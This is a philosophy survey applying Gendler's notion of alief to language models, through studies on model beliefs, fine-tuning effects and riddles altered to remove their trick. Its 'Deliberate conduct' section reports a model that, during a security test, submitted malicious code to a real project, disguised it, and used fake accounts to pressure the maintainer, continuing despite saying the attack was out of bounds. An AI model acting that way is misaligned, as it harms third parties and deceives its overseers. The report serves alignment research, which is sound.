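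Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, doubt that there is room for alief where Gendler places it, between a person's reasons and a purely physical cause. They argue that the content of a state can explain why someone acts only if the state represents the world as being a certain way. A sign reading "Dangerous cliff" at the edge of a cliff gives a walker a reason to stop, but a scrap of paper with the word "cliff" on it, found in a drawer, does not. If an alief is like the sign, it resembles an irrational belief in a mind with sealed compartments. If it is like the scrap, it may cause movements, but they are no longer recognizable as things the person does for a reason.

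They also reject Gendler's argument, based on the "not poison" label, that alief does not involve accepting anything as true. They think Gendler confuses the cue with the state it produces. The label read "not poison," but it may have made some part of the subjects' minds accept that there was poison.

Their dilemma has more force in some cases than others. People don't tremble for a reason, so a state that merely causes trembling fully explains it. Choosing the other cup of Kool-Aid is an action, so an alief that explains it does need to resemble a reason. Gendler's concept covers both cases, which makes it useful for describing behavior but hard to defend as a single kind of explanation.

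In *Believe It or Not*, J. Robert Thompson (2016) objects that alief is an unnecessary category. Philosophers already distinguish judgments a person makes explicitly, beliefs she holds without currently thinking about them, and consequences she would accept if she thought them through. Below all of these, Stephen Stich placed "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs but which the person cannot report or readily reason with. Thompson argues that a conflict between what someone professes and a standing belief she holds implicitly is not mysterious enough to require a further category. He also warns that anyone who adds alief for this reason will find equally good reasons to add many more. Gendler therefore needs a case that none of the older categories can handle. The Skywalk is a reasonable candidate, since visitors' fear does not seem subdoxastic if they can report it, but it fits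 none of the varieties of belief comfortably.

### In-between belief and context

Unlike the objections so far, Eric Schwitzgebel's doesn't assume that people believe what they say they believe. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) separates judging, which happens at a moment, from believing, which is a lasting tendency to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so when asked, but will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. A person who has only some of these tendencies is in between believing and not believing.

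Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is systematically biased in her behavior. She is more surprised when a Black student makes a good comment than when a white student does, and the bias affects her grading. Philosophers disagree about whether she believes in equality, doesn't believe in it, alternates between the two, or believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. Gendler thinks she believes in equality and alieves the opposite. Schwitzgebel thinks no simple answer is correct. He compares the question to asking whether a computer is stable if it tends to crash only after a print job. The useful answer is to describe when it crashes.

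Another of his examples involves neither prejudice nor fear. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He understands at once that he needs another route, but the next morning he drives toward the closed bridge, and the day after he does it again. This is much like Gendler's search for her missing wallet, except that Ben isn't thinking about the closure while he drives.

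In-between belief suits Juliet because so much of her behavior is discordant. It suits the Skywalk visitor less well because only her trembling is discordant, and Gendler would say that the trembling isn't part of her belief. Gendler and Schwitzgebel disagree partly about how much a person's automatic reactions should count in deciding what that person believes.

Miri Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, suggests that behaviour at odds with a stated belief sometimes shows an alief and sometimes shows a second, contradictory belief. She contrasts a visitor who steps onto the Skywalk hesitantly with a phobic visitor who says it is safe but refuses to step onto it. On her account, both believe that the platform is safe, but the hesitant visitor also has an alief, whereas the phobic visitor also believes that it is dangerous. Albahari bases this distinction on the functions of the two states.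 The biological function of beliefs is to track how things are and, together with desires, to guide action. The function of aliefs is to speed up reactions by linking a stimulus to a feeling and a readiness to behave in some way. Hesitation is a sign of such readiness, whereas refusing to step onto the platform is an action that makes sense for someone who believes it is dangerous and wants to be safe.

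This gives alief a positive role, so it is a good answer to critics who see only a mixture of other states. It also limits alief to fewer cases than Gendler wanted. The research on spider phobia suggests instead that the phobic visitor has the same reaction as everyone else but is less able to override it. To decide between the two explanations, an experimenter would need to test whether her supposed second belief affects her behavior away from the cue, for example in the advice she would give a friend about visiting.

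### Changing with evidence or with habit

Gendler's clearest distinction between the two states is that beliefs change with evidence and aliefs change with habit. One objection is that this defines alief as whatever fails to meet the standard of rationality set for belief. The category then includes both acquired habits and innate instincts, and failing the same standard doesn't make them alike. Albahari's account avoids this objection because it also describes what aliefs do.

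The contrast is also less sharp than it seems, since automatic reactions sometimes follow the facts. Nagel describes a gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money overall. Before they could say that the decks differed, players began to favor the good ones and to sweat slightly when about to draw from the bad ones. Other researchers dispute how little the players knew at that stage, but they agree that people can choose well without first making a conscious judgment.

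Nagel also cites Olson and Fazio (2006), who showed white Americans a long stream of words and images. Hidden in it were many pairings of Black faces with positive words or images and white faces with negative ones. Participants who had seen the pairings no longer showed the usual delay in recognizing positive words after a Black face, even two days later, but their answers to questionnaires about race did not change. So the automatic reaction did respond to the world, specifically to how often things had appeared together.

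Gawronski and Strack (2004) found the opposite pattern. When people accepted a small payment for expressing a view they didn't hold, their stated attitudes shifted toward it, while their automatic attitudes stayed the same. Together the two experiments suggest that stated and automatic attitudes change through different processes, which supports Gendler's distinction. They don't show that stated attitudes track the truth better, because Gawronski and Strack's participants changed their minds to make sense of their own behavior, not because they had learned anything.

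Beliefs often resist evidence. Mandelbaum mentions studies in which people who read inconclusive evidence against their view became more confident in it, and doomsday cults whose faith grew after the predicted date had passed. Glüer and Wikforss add paranoid and phobic beliefs. Gendler admitted that her principle was too strong as stated and tentatively suggested that people who hold such beliefs somehow distort the evidence.

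Even so, Mandelbaum thinks that insensitivity to evidence is the best hope for showing that alief is a real kind. He sets two conditions. The alief must have propositional content, because a mere association can't respond to evidence, so its failure to respond would show nothing. There must also be a case in which new evidence changes the person's belief while the alief persists. The sugar experiments come close, since the subjects had excellent evidence that both bottles contained sugar and were reluctant anyway. But an unconscious belief that one bottle contained poison would produce the same reluctance if it were just as insensitive to evidence.

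Miyazono offers a way to meet the first condition without turning aliefs into beliefs. The philosopher Ruth Millikan distinguished representations that describe how things are, representations that direct behavior, and "pushmi-pullyu" representations that do both. To the animals that hear it, for example, an alarm call means both that a predator is near and that it is time to run, and they don't need to combine a fact with a wish to respond. Miyazono attributes much of the mismatch between belief and behavior to states of this kind. Such a state isn't a hodgepodge, because a single representation both describes and directs. It can also be about a particular thing, which answers Mandelbaum's question about the bottle and the window. Miyazono develops the account mainly for the Skywalk and only suggests that it might extend to Gendler's other examples, so it is not yet clear how much of the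 disunity objection it answers.

### What the objections predict about learned associations

Each objection leads to a different expectation about systems whose reactions come from training, such as language models. Binding is the easiest to test. Suppose a user makes two unrelated requests in one message, and only one contains an alarming word. If the model's reaction is a loose association of the kind Mandelbaum describes, the word should make the model warier of both requests. If the model becomes warier of only the request containing the word, its reaction is tied to a particular object, as the subjects' reaction was to the bottle.

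The bandana example suggests that an experimenter could test for inference by leaving the cue in place and adding a fact that removes the reason for the reaction. A weaker reaction would not be enough to show reasoning, because reassuring words in the added sentence might have weakened it through their own associations. A better test compares two sentences that contain the same words in different orders, only one of which makes the request safe. A model relying only on word associations would treat both much the same way.

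If Tarr's microvalences have a counterpart in models, every word carries learned associations, so finding them for a particular word would be little evidence of alief. The evidence would have to be a conflict between an association and the model's explicit claims. The disunity objection implies that similar-looking mistakes may have different causes, in which case training a model out of one would not fix the others. And if models are like people with spider phobia, a model that gives in to a cue and one that does not may have equally strong associations but differ in whatever lets one of them override the reaction.

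If Kwong is right, or if Mandelbaum is right to suspect that people hold contradictory beliefs, then the wrong answer rests on something the model treats as true. That false belief should also affect other answers, for instance when someone asks about its consequences without repeating the cue. An alief would tend to affect answers only when the cue or something similar is present. On Schwitzgebel's view, it would be a mistake to expect a verdict on what the model believes, and more useful to record which prompts produce which answer, as with the computer that crashes after printing. Albahari's distinction suggests treating a model that answers with an unnecessary warning differently from one that refuses outright.

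The test of evidence against habit works differently in models. As Gottlieb and colleagues point out, nothing a user types changes a model's weights. An argument in one conversation therefore can't alter the facts or habits the model brings to the next. If this resistance to argument were the mark of alief, everything in the weights would count as alief, including the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Mandelbaum's test can distinguish alief from belief only within a single conversation, where new evidence in the prompt may change what the model avows but not its response to the cue.

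## Whether language models have beliefs for a habit to contradict

A belief-discordant alief requires a belief that it conflicts with. If a language model's statements and choices had no consistency, a strange answer would not contradict anything. The comparison with alief therefore depends on whether models have beliefs, or at least states that function as beliefs.

### What could count as a belief in a model

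Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its actions, on the assumption that it acts rationally. If a man packs an umbrella, shuts the windows and cancels a picnic, he believes it will rain, because that belief makes sense of everything he did. A system can meet this standard without being conscious. Representationalists also require an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and helps to produce the behavior.

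Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both theories and find strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The game has far too many positions for the model to have memorized them. But belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for these is inconclusive. Models' behavior in games suggests that they form plans, but their outputs may not be stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals.

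In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if its behavior can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. The word is therefore usable while the question of whether language models have beliefs is open. For example, a programmer can ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, since the answer predicts which commands it will use, without having a view about machine minds.

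Quasi-belief is enough for the comparison with alief because the comparison concerns the role a state plays. Some object that models are too erratic to interpret in this way. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough, although models will lack quasi-beliefs in areas where they are too inconsistent. So when a model gives conflicting answers about something, it may have a quasi-belief that a habit sometimes overrides, or it may have no definite quasi-belief on the matter, much as Schwitzgebel would say of a person who is in between believing and not believing. The first description needs evidence that the model is consistent whenever the habit's cue is absent.

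### Four requirements for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that behavior is a poor guide to what models believe. A researcher can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose which event will earn them a dollar if it happens. A model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model and restart it in the same state, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism by which the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks in deciding what to write.

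They set four requirements. Accuracy means that the representation generally marks true sentences as true and false ones as false. Coherence means that its classifications are consistent, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true. Uniformity means that it works the same way across subjects, such as geography and medicine. Use means that the model uses it to produce its output. A representation can meet each requirement to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

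*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* applies all four requirements to current models. Large models did well on accuracy and use but were only moderately coherent. Uniformity depended on how the probe was trained. Training probes on varied material produced a direction in the activations that marked truth consistently across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

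Coherence matters most for alief because if a model internally represents a statement as true and one of its consequences as false, it is hard to say which of the two a habit contradicts. People's beliefs aren't fully coherent either, so moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, but it does make a single probe reading weak evidence of what a model believes.

### One number behind sixteen answers

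Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the interpretationist idea using only models' behavior in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They reasoned that if a model has a belief about an unknown fact, a single number for its degree of confidence should predict its answers to many different questions that depend on that fact.

The unknown facts were of three very different kinds. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, including age, body mass index and history of high blood pressure, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The rest described social science experiments, and the unknown was which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

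Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases of each kind and asked for 16 outputs per case. Three were judgments of likelihood: a probability between 0 and 1, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, one of which was a plain question, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. The remaining 12 presented four trade-offs in three ways each. For example, they might tell the model to screen if the chance of disease was at least 20 percent, tell it that missing a case was four times as costly as screening a healthy person, or offer it a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. These three versions pose the same decision to anyone who wants the best average outcome.

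To analyze the answers, Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. Once z is fixed, the 16 outputs should have nothing else in common. For the yes-or-no decisions, the equation is:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that the model answers yes, given its degree of belief z. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50 percent, positive above that and negative below. The constants α and β depend on the type of question but not on the particular case. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely.

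Together, α and β describe how the model turns belief into action. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) equals −α/β, which gives its threshold for acting. β determines how sharply it switches from no to yes around that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 percent. If β is 5, the model says yes about 2 percent of the time when z is 0.1 and about 94 percent of the time when z is 0.3, so it almost follows a fixed rule. If β is 1, those values of z give about 31 and 63 percent, so its belief has only a modest effect on its choices. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models had weak, noisy relationships like the one with β at 1, while stronger models came closer to applying a threshold.

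A hidden number z would be weak evidence if it could mean anything, so Smolin and Wilder tied it to the probability scale by assuming that the probabilities a model reports vary around z. They also tested predictions on cases they had not used to estimate the constants. They estimated z from a model's three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

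Smolin and Wilder measured the accuracy of their predictions by concordance and R². Concordance is how often the predictions correctly order two cases that the model responded to differently, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the model's answers that the predictions account for. The most capable of the nine models had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 and an R² of about 60 to 90 percent, while weaker models scored much lower. The strongest models remained predictable even when the researchers estimated the constants from two ways of posing the decision and applied them to the third, or from two of the three subject areas and applied them to the third.

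The probability a capable model reports when asked directly is also good evidence of its belief, at least on questions like these. In the best models, that probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers.

### What a good fit leaves for alief

These results provide much of the background needed for a discordant alief. A capable model's reported probabilities, hypothetical bets and other decisions correspond to three of Gendler's marks of belief, and all indicate the same degree of confidence. The bets were informative even though no one could pay the model, which suggests that Herrmann and Levinstein were too pessimistic about behavioral evidence. If such a model then gives an answer that conflicts with these measures, the answer contradicts a belief.

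But the better one number predicts what a model does, the less a second state could explain. Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and the predictions hardly changed. If something like alarm had varied from patient to patient and affected decisions separately from the model's belief about the disease, the second number should have captured it. Alief can't explain all of the remaining variation either, because some of it was chance. Smolin and Wilder ran the models at a setting that makes their answers partly random.

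Their experiment was not designed to trigger an alief, however. The cases included nothing like a famous riddle or an alarming phrase, and the prompts asked the model to give its reasoning before it answered, which favors considered judgment over an automatic response. Skywalk visitors would likewise show very consistent beliefs if they answered a questionnaire about the strength of glass without stepping onto the walkway.

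The equation can also miss a habit. If the word "bet" made a model equally reluctant in every case, the reluctance would change α for betting questions, and z would still predict the answers well. Something like this happened with weaker models, which often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the same decision described in terms of costs or probabilities. Their belief about the patient was the same and only the wording had changed, as with Gendler's "13" and "7 + 6". Smolin and Wilder don't say whether this was irrational, since a cautious person may reasonably avoid bets. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

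Strong models have definite beliefs but react less to wording, so alief is harder to find in them. Weaker models react more to wording, but alief is harder to recognize in them because their behavior gives less reason to credit them with a definite belief. The best candidates for alief are therefore errors that a strong model makes reliably when some cue is present, but whose other answers are consistent. Such errors could be common in one type of prompt and barely lower the model's average predictability, just as a visitor who trembles on the Skywalk for a few minutes is still about as predictable overall.

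A further experiment shows why the avowal and the response should come from the same conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked the model for a probability five times after each passage. The passage the model was continuing accounted for about half the variation in its answers to a single case. Models evidently form part of their belief while reasoning. This fits Chalmers's view that a person talking to a chatbot is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. It also counts against Gottlieb and colleagues' claim that nothing in a conversation can become a belief. If a model states a fact in one chat and ignores it in another, it may have reached different beliefs in each.

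### Confidence that does not match action

Pal and colleagues (2025), however, reported in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that the confidence models express does not match their actions. Smolin and Wilder cite this as one of several reasons to doubt that models are coherent. They give the example of a model that assigns an event a 60 percent chance but refuses a bet on it at two-to-one odds, which it should expect to profit from. They reply that people also do such things, because turning a vague belief into a number or a choice is imprecise.

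The two findings can both be true. Suppose a model reports 90 percent confidence whenever it acts as if it were 70 percent sure, and 60 percent whenever it acts as if it were 40 percent sure. Its reports never match its actions, but an observer who knows the pattern can predict one from the other. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models are often like this, with one belief behind all their answers but no consistent scale for expressing it. A mismatch is alief only if it appears with a particular cue and disappears without it, so a model whose mismatch is constant isn't alieving anything, and neither is a person who habitually overstates her confidence.

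### Training a reaction can also train a belief

A habit can contradict a belief only if training can instill the habit without changing the belief. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found that training doesn't always leave the belief unchanged. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which is the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy. In this theory, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, what she notices, how she explains events and how she copes.

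Wu and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on about 343 reactions written from one of six core beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions hardly ever named the belief. The models then answered a questionnaire that described situations and offered six replies to each, one for every belief. If the models had only learned to associate certain words, their choices on new types of question should have changed in no particular direction. If they had picked up a gloomy or cheerful tone, they should have chosen replies expressing all three negative or all three positive beliefs more often. If they had acquired the belief itself, replies expressing that belief should have increased most.

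The results mainly favored belief. On types of question that the training hadn't covered, models chose replies expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, from a baseline of about 17 percent. Tone explained only part of the change. When a model chose a reply with the trained tone, it picked the trained belief 46 to 52 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from tone alone. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

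The training also changed behavior on unrelated tasks. When they had to answer factual questions, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable did as well as those trained on the opposite belief. When "I don't know" was an option, the first group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions could answer correctly. This reticence is what one would expect from something that believes itself incapable, so it agrees with one of the model's beliefs. It at first looks like alief because it conceals another, the model's belief about the answer.

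This complicates Gendler's contrast between beliefs, which change with evidence, and aliefs, which change with practice, because here practice seems to have changed both. A model trained to avoid certain requests might likewise have come to treat them as dangerous, in which case its behavior would not be belief-discordant. However, Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and they did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence, as Mandelbaum's test requires. In one model, the effect also depended little on the situation. When they subtracted each reply's score after a neutral prompt, the shift fell to about 6 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. That model may have acquired a general preference for certain sentences more than a view that it applied to each event.

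Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that training can also change what a model says while barely changing its internal representation of truth. They had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and used probes to score false claims that the figure would have accepted, for instance that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. On their scale, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. Fine-tuning a large model on 300 answers written in character raised the score of such claims by only 0.05. When the researchers presented one of these claims as the model's own and then challenged it, the model stood by the claim 14 percent of the time.

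A more thorough method trained the model on a written account of the character and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. This raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62 percent of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether it is true.

Both groups used around 300 examples and fine-tuned some of the same models, so the amount of training does not explain the different outcomes. One possible reason is that a model learns a lot about light in pretraining but has little reason to hold a settled view of its own worth. Wu and colleagues found that no core belief dominated the models' choices before fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, habits will most often conflict with beliefs about well-documented facts. The role-playing models are still not examples of alief. A model that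 speaks as Darwin is closer to an actor than to the Skywalk visitor, because it was prompted to play a part.

### Deliberate conduct

Some gaps between what a model says and what it does are not reflexive. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools, adding evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.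 With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run when the researchers let it continue the task. Five other models often showed a similar gap. As with alief, what the model did conflicted with what it said. But an alief readies a quick response to a cue, while Mythos 5 planned over many steps and reasoned about how to disguise its code. It also gave bad arguments for continuing, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task, and suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions. Gendler's closest case is the self-deceived parent, which is not a case of alief.

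## Altered riddles answered as if they were the originals

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A language model that still brings up the horse is showing familiar-pattern override, which means it answers the well-known version of a problem although the prompt states a different one. This looks like a promising case of alief, because the riddle's wording would be the cue and the stock answer would be the response it primes.

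### Thirty riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over. Another original describes something that has cities but no houses and forests but no trees, and the answer is a map. In the altered version, it has houses and trees too, so the answer is Earth.

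The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, for 5,400 responses. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model scored the responses, and its scores agreed closely with those of a person who scored 240 of them. A hundred adults at Princeton also answered six items each on paper.

The models answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones, which had the trick removed. People did the opposite, getting 50.5 percent of the real riddles right and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, where 90.8 percent of their errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

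The scoring was lenient. In the actual test, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night, and the scorer accepted the odd but consistent answer that his horse is named Sunday, as long as the answer had him leaving on Monday. The gap therefore doesn't come from penalizing models for fanciful answers, and stricter scoring gave the same pattern.

The comparison with people is less informative than it looks, because most participants had no stock answer to suppress. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, and these made up only eight of the 600 answers. Their results therefore show how people who don't know the original riddle handle an altered version, but not whether people who know it by heart would also give the original answer.

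The models might also be making a sensible guess. Someone who asks "How is this possible?" usually has a puzzle in mind, and text that looks like a riddle usually needs a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models are still failing to check the question's wording. The guess could be sensible and still resemble an alief, since aliefs also respond to how things usually are.

### Recalling the riddle

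To test whether the models made these errors because they had memorized the original riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of each original and told it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the real text. The models that recalled the most, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly.

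Better recall of a riddle was associated with better answers to it and worse answers to its altered version. For each standard deviation of improvement in recall, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. With an improvement of one standard deviation, a model that had a 50 percent chance on both would have about a 59 percent chance on the original and 43 percent on the altered version. The analysis accounted for differences in models' overall performance and riddles' difficulty, so neither explains the opposite associations.

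This is good evidence that a learned association causes the errors, but the association doesn't determine the answer by itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same number of riddles almost exactly, yet Gemini got 86 percent of the altered riddles right and Claude only 35 percent. As with spider phobia, the models may differ in how well they override the reaction rather than in whether they have it.

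All nine models answered without extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it replies. The results therefore can't show whether a model that spelled out the altered premise would still give the old answer, and the comparison with alief depends on that question.

### The same problem in other words

If the wording is the cue, a problem with the same logic but different wording should be easier. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using 97 famous puzzles that they had edited to make the answers obvious. Several of the models they tested reasoned at length before answering.

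In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color? The standard solution is to add the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones and find the remainder on dividing by 3. No meeting changes that remainder. The sum starts at 43, which leaves a remainder of 1. If all 45 chameleons were the same color, the sum would be 45, 90 or 0, all of which leave 0, so they can't all end up the same color.

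Malek and colleagues changed the number of purple chameleons in the riddle from 13 to 15, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and the whole island turns maroon. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it used the remainder calculation from the original riddle. The sum in that calculation is now 45, which leaves a remainder of 0, as does an all-maroon island. Matching remainders don't prove that the chameleons can get there, so the argument was incomplete as well as unnecessary. But o1 had clearly processed the new number, since its calculation used it. It applied the familiar procedure to the correct facts, much as Gendler looked for her wallet while explaining that she didn't have it.

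Usually the familiar procedure led to a wrong answer. o1 scored 86.7 percent on the original puzzles and 59.8 percent on the easy versions. OpenAI's later model o3 fell from 87.6 to 74.2 percent, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, fell from 75.3 to 19.6 percent. In 22 of its 97 solutions to the easy versions, o1 copied the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong.

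Malek and colleagues then took 64 of the easy puzzles and changed the setting while keeping the logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. Every model did better on these versions. The score rose from 50 to 59 percent for o1, from 55 to 66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 33 to 52 for GPT-4o. It rose only from 75 to 80 for o3, a difference of about three puzzles.

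The famous wording therefore causes some of the errors, as expected if it acts as a cue. But models still missed at least a fifth of the reworded puzzles, so other weaknesses account for many of the remaining errors. Rewording may also have made some puzzles clearer.

### Illusions that aren't there

Models that interpret images make a similar mistake. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew a version in which one line was much longer and asked models which line was longer. He made altered versions of ten illusions, including an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognized the real illusions but also treated most of the altered images as illusions. They also reported illusions in some plain images included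 as controls.

Poor vision could also explain these errors. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished poor vision from recall by removing the parts of each picture that create the illusion, such as the arrowheads. A model that can't see that two lines differ should fail with or without the arrowheads, while a model that is recalling the illusion should fail mainly when they are present.

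To count as correct, a model had to answer both a question such as "Are they the same?" and its opposite. GPT-5 scored 91.7 percent on the classic illusions and 4.5 percent once the researchers had changed the pictures so that the usual answer was wrong. Without the misleading parts, it scored 96.6 percent on the unaltered pictures and 52.2 percent on the altered ones. Sun and colleagues divide one drop by the other:

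R = (91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2) ≈ 2

An R well above 1 means that the familiar illusion causes extra errors. An R well below 1 means that the model struggles with the altered pictures whether or not they resemble an illusion. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an R of 0.13, so its errors come mostly from poor vision. Claude Opus 4.1 had an R close to 1. The same wrong answer can therefore have different causes in different models, as one would expect from the disunity objection to alief.

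GPT-5's result fits the third of the five questions well, since its answer followed how the illusion looked rather than the actual lengths of the lines. The result doesn't show that GPT-5 knew the answer was wrong, and *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) suggests that some models don't know. It tested models on both how a picture looks and how it really is. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered both questions correctly for real illusions, but for fake ones they tended to get only the appearance right. In those cases they stated something false even when asked directly about the facts, so their answer didn't contradict any true belief they had stated.

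### Misreading or discordance?

A model can give the original answer to an altered riddle in two ways, and the output looks the same in both. It may misread the prompt, taking Monday for Friday, and so simply get the question wrong. Or it may register that the cowboy leaves on Monday and still answer that the horse is named Friday. Alief is a possible explanation only in the second case, because only there does the answer contradict something the model believes.

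Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, come closer to telling these apart because they examined the models' written reasoning. They made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with different answers from the originals. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants. The best, o3, solved 59.7 percent of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4 percent and GPT-4o 29.5 percent.

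Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split 50 chains of thought from five small open models into steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion. A step could have a faulty premise, a conclusion that didn't follow from its premise, or both. About half of the steps were sound. About a fifth of the faulty premises were misreadings that distorted what the puzzle said. Slightly more were assumptions that the puzzle didn't support, and about a quarter were true but too weak to support the conclusion.

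So misreading is common but not the main fault. These figures are rough because they come from an automatic grader that agreed with human graders only 71 percent of the time. They also cover all mistakes, including those unrelated to the original puzzle.

In an old riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of assassins and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions, which have starved to death. In one variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all repeated "3 days" correctly and still chose the lions, explaining that lions can't survive that long without food or would be too weak to hurt him.

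The altered riddle states the changed premise, but the models still give the old answer. Rozin's subjects who hesitated over the cyanide label admitted they had no reason to, whereas the models made up a false one. We can call this discordance only if we know that the same model, when asked plainly, says a lion is dangerous after three days without food. It very probably would, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report asking.

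The variant is also a poor test of accuracy. Its official answer is the room of fire, because the fires are in a fireplace, and a careful reader might well disagree. Another variant has three ants on a triangle that all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes a collision impossible. Models gave the answer to the original, in which each ant picks a direction at random. One model noted the wording and said it was reading it as "randomly pick a direction". That is a fair guess at what the puzzle's author meant, since a choice with only one option can't be random.

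### Noticing a condition and explaining it away

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built the distinction between misreading and discordance into their scoring. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzle questions based on ten famous puzzles. A judge, itself a language model, read the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought and decided whether the model had understood the stated conditions. The main score counts only the attempts that passed:

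p-pass@1 = Σ(cₖ · pₖ) / Σpₖ

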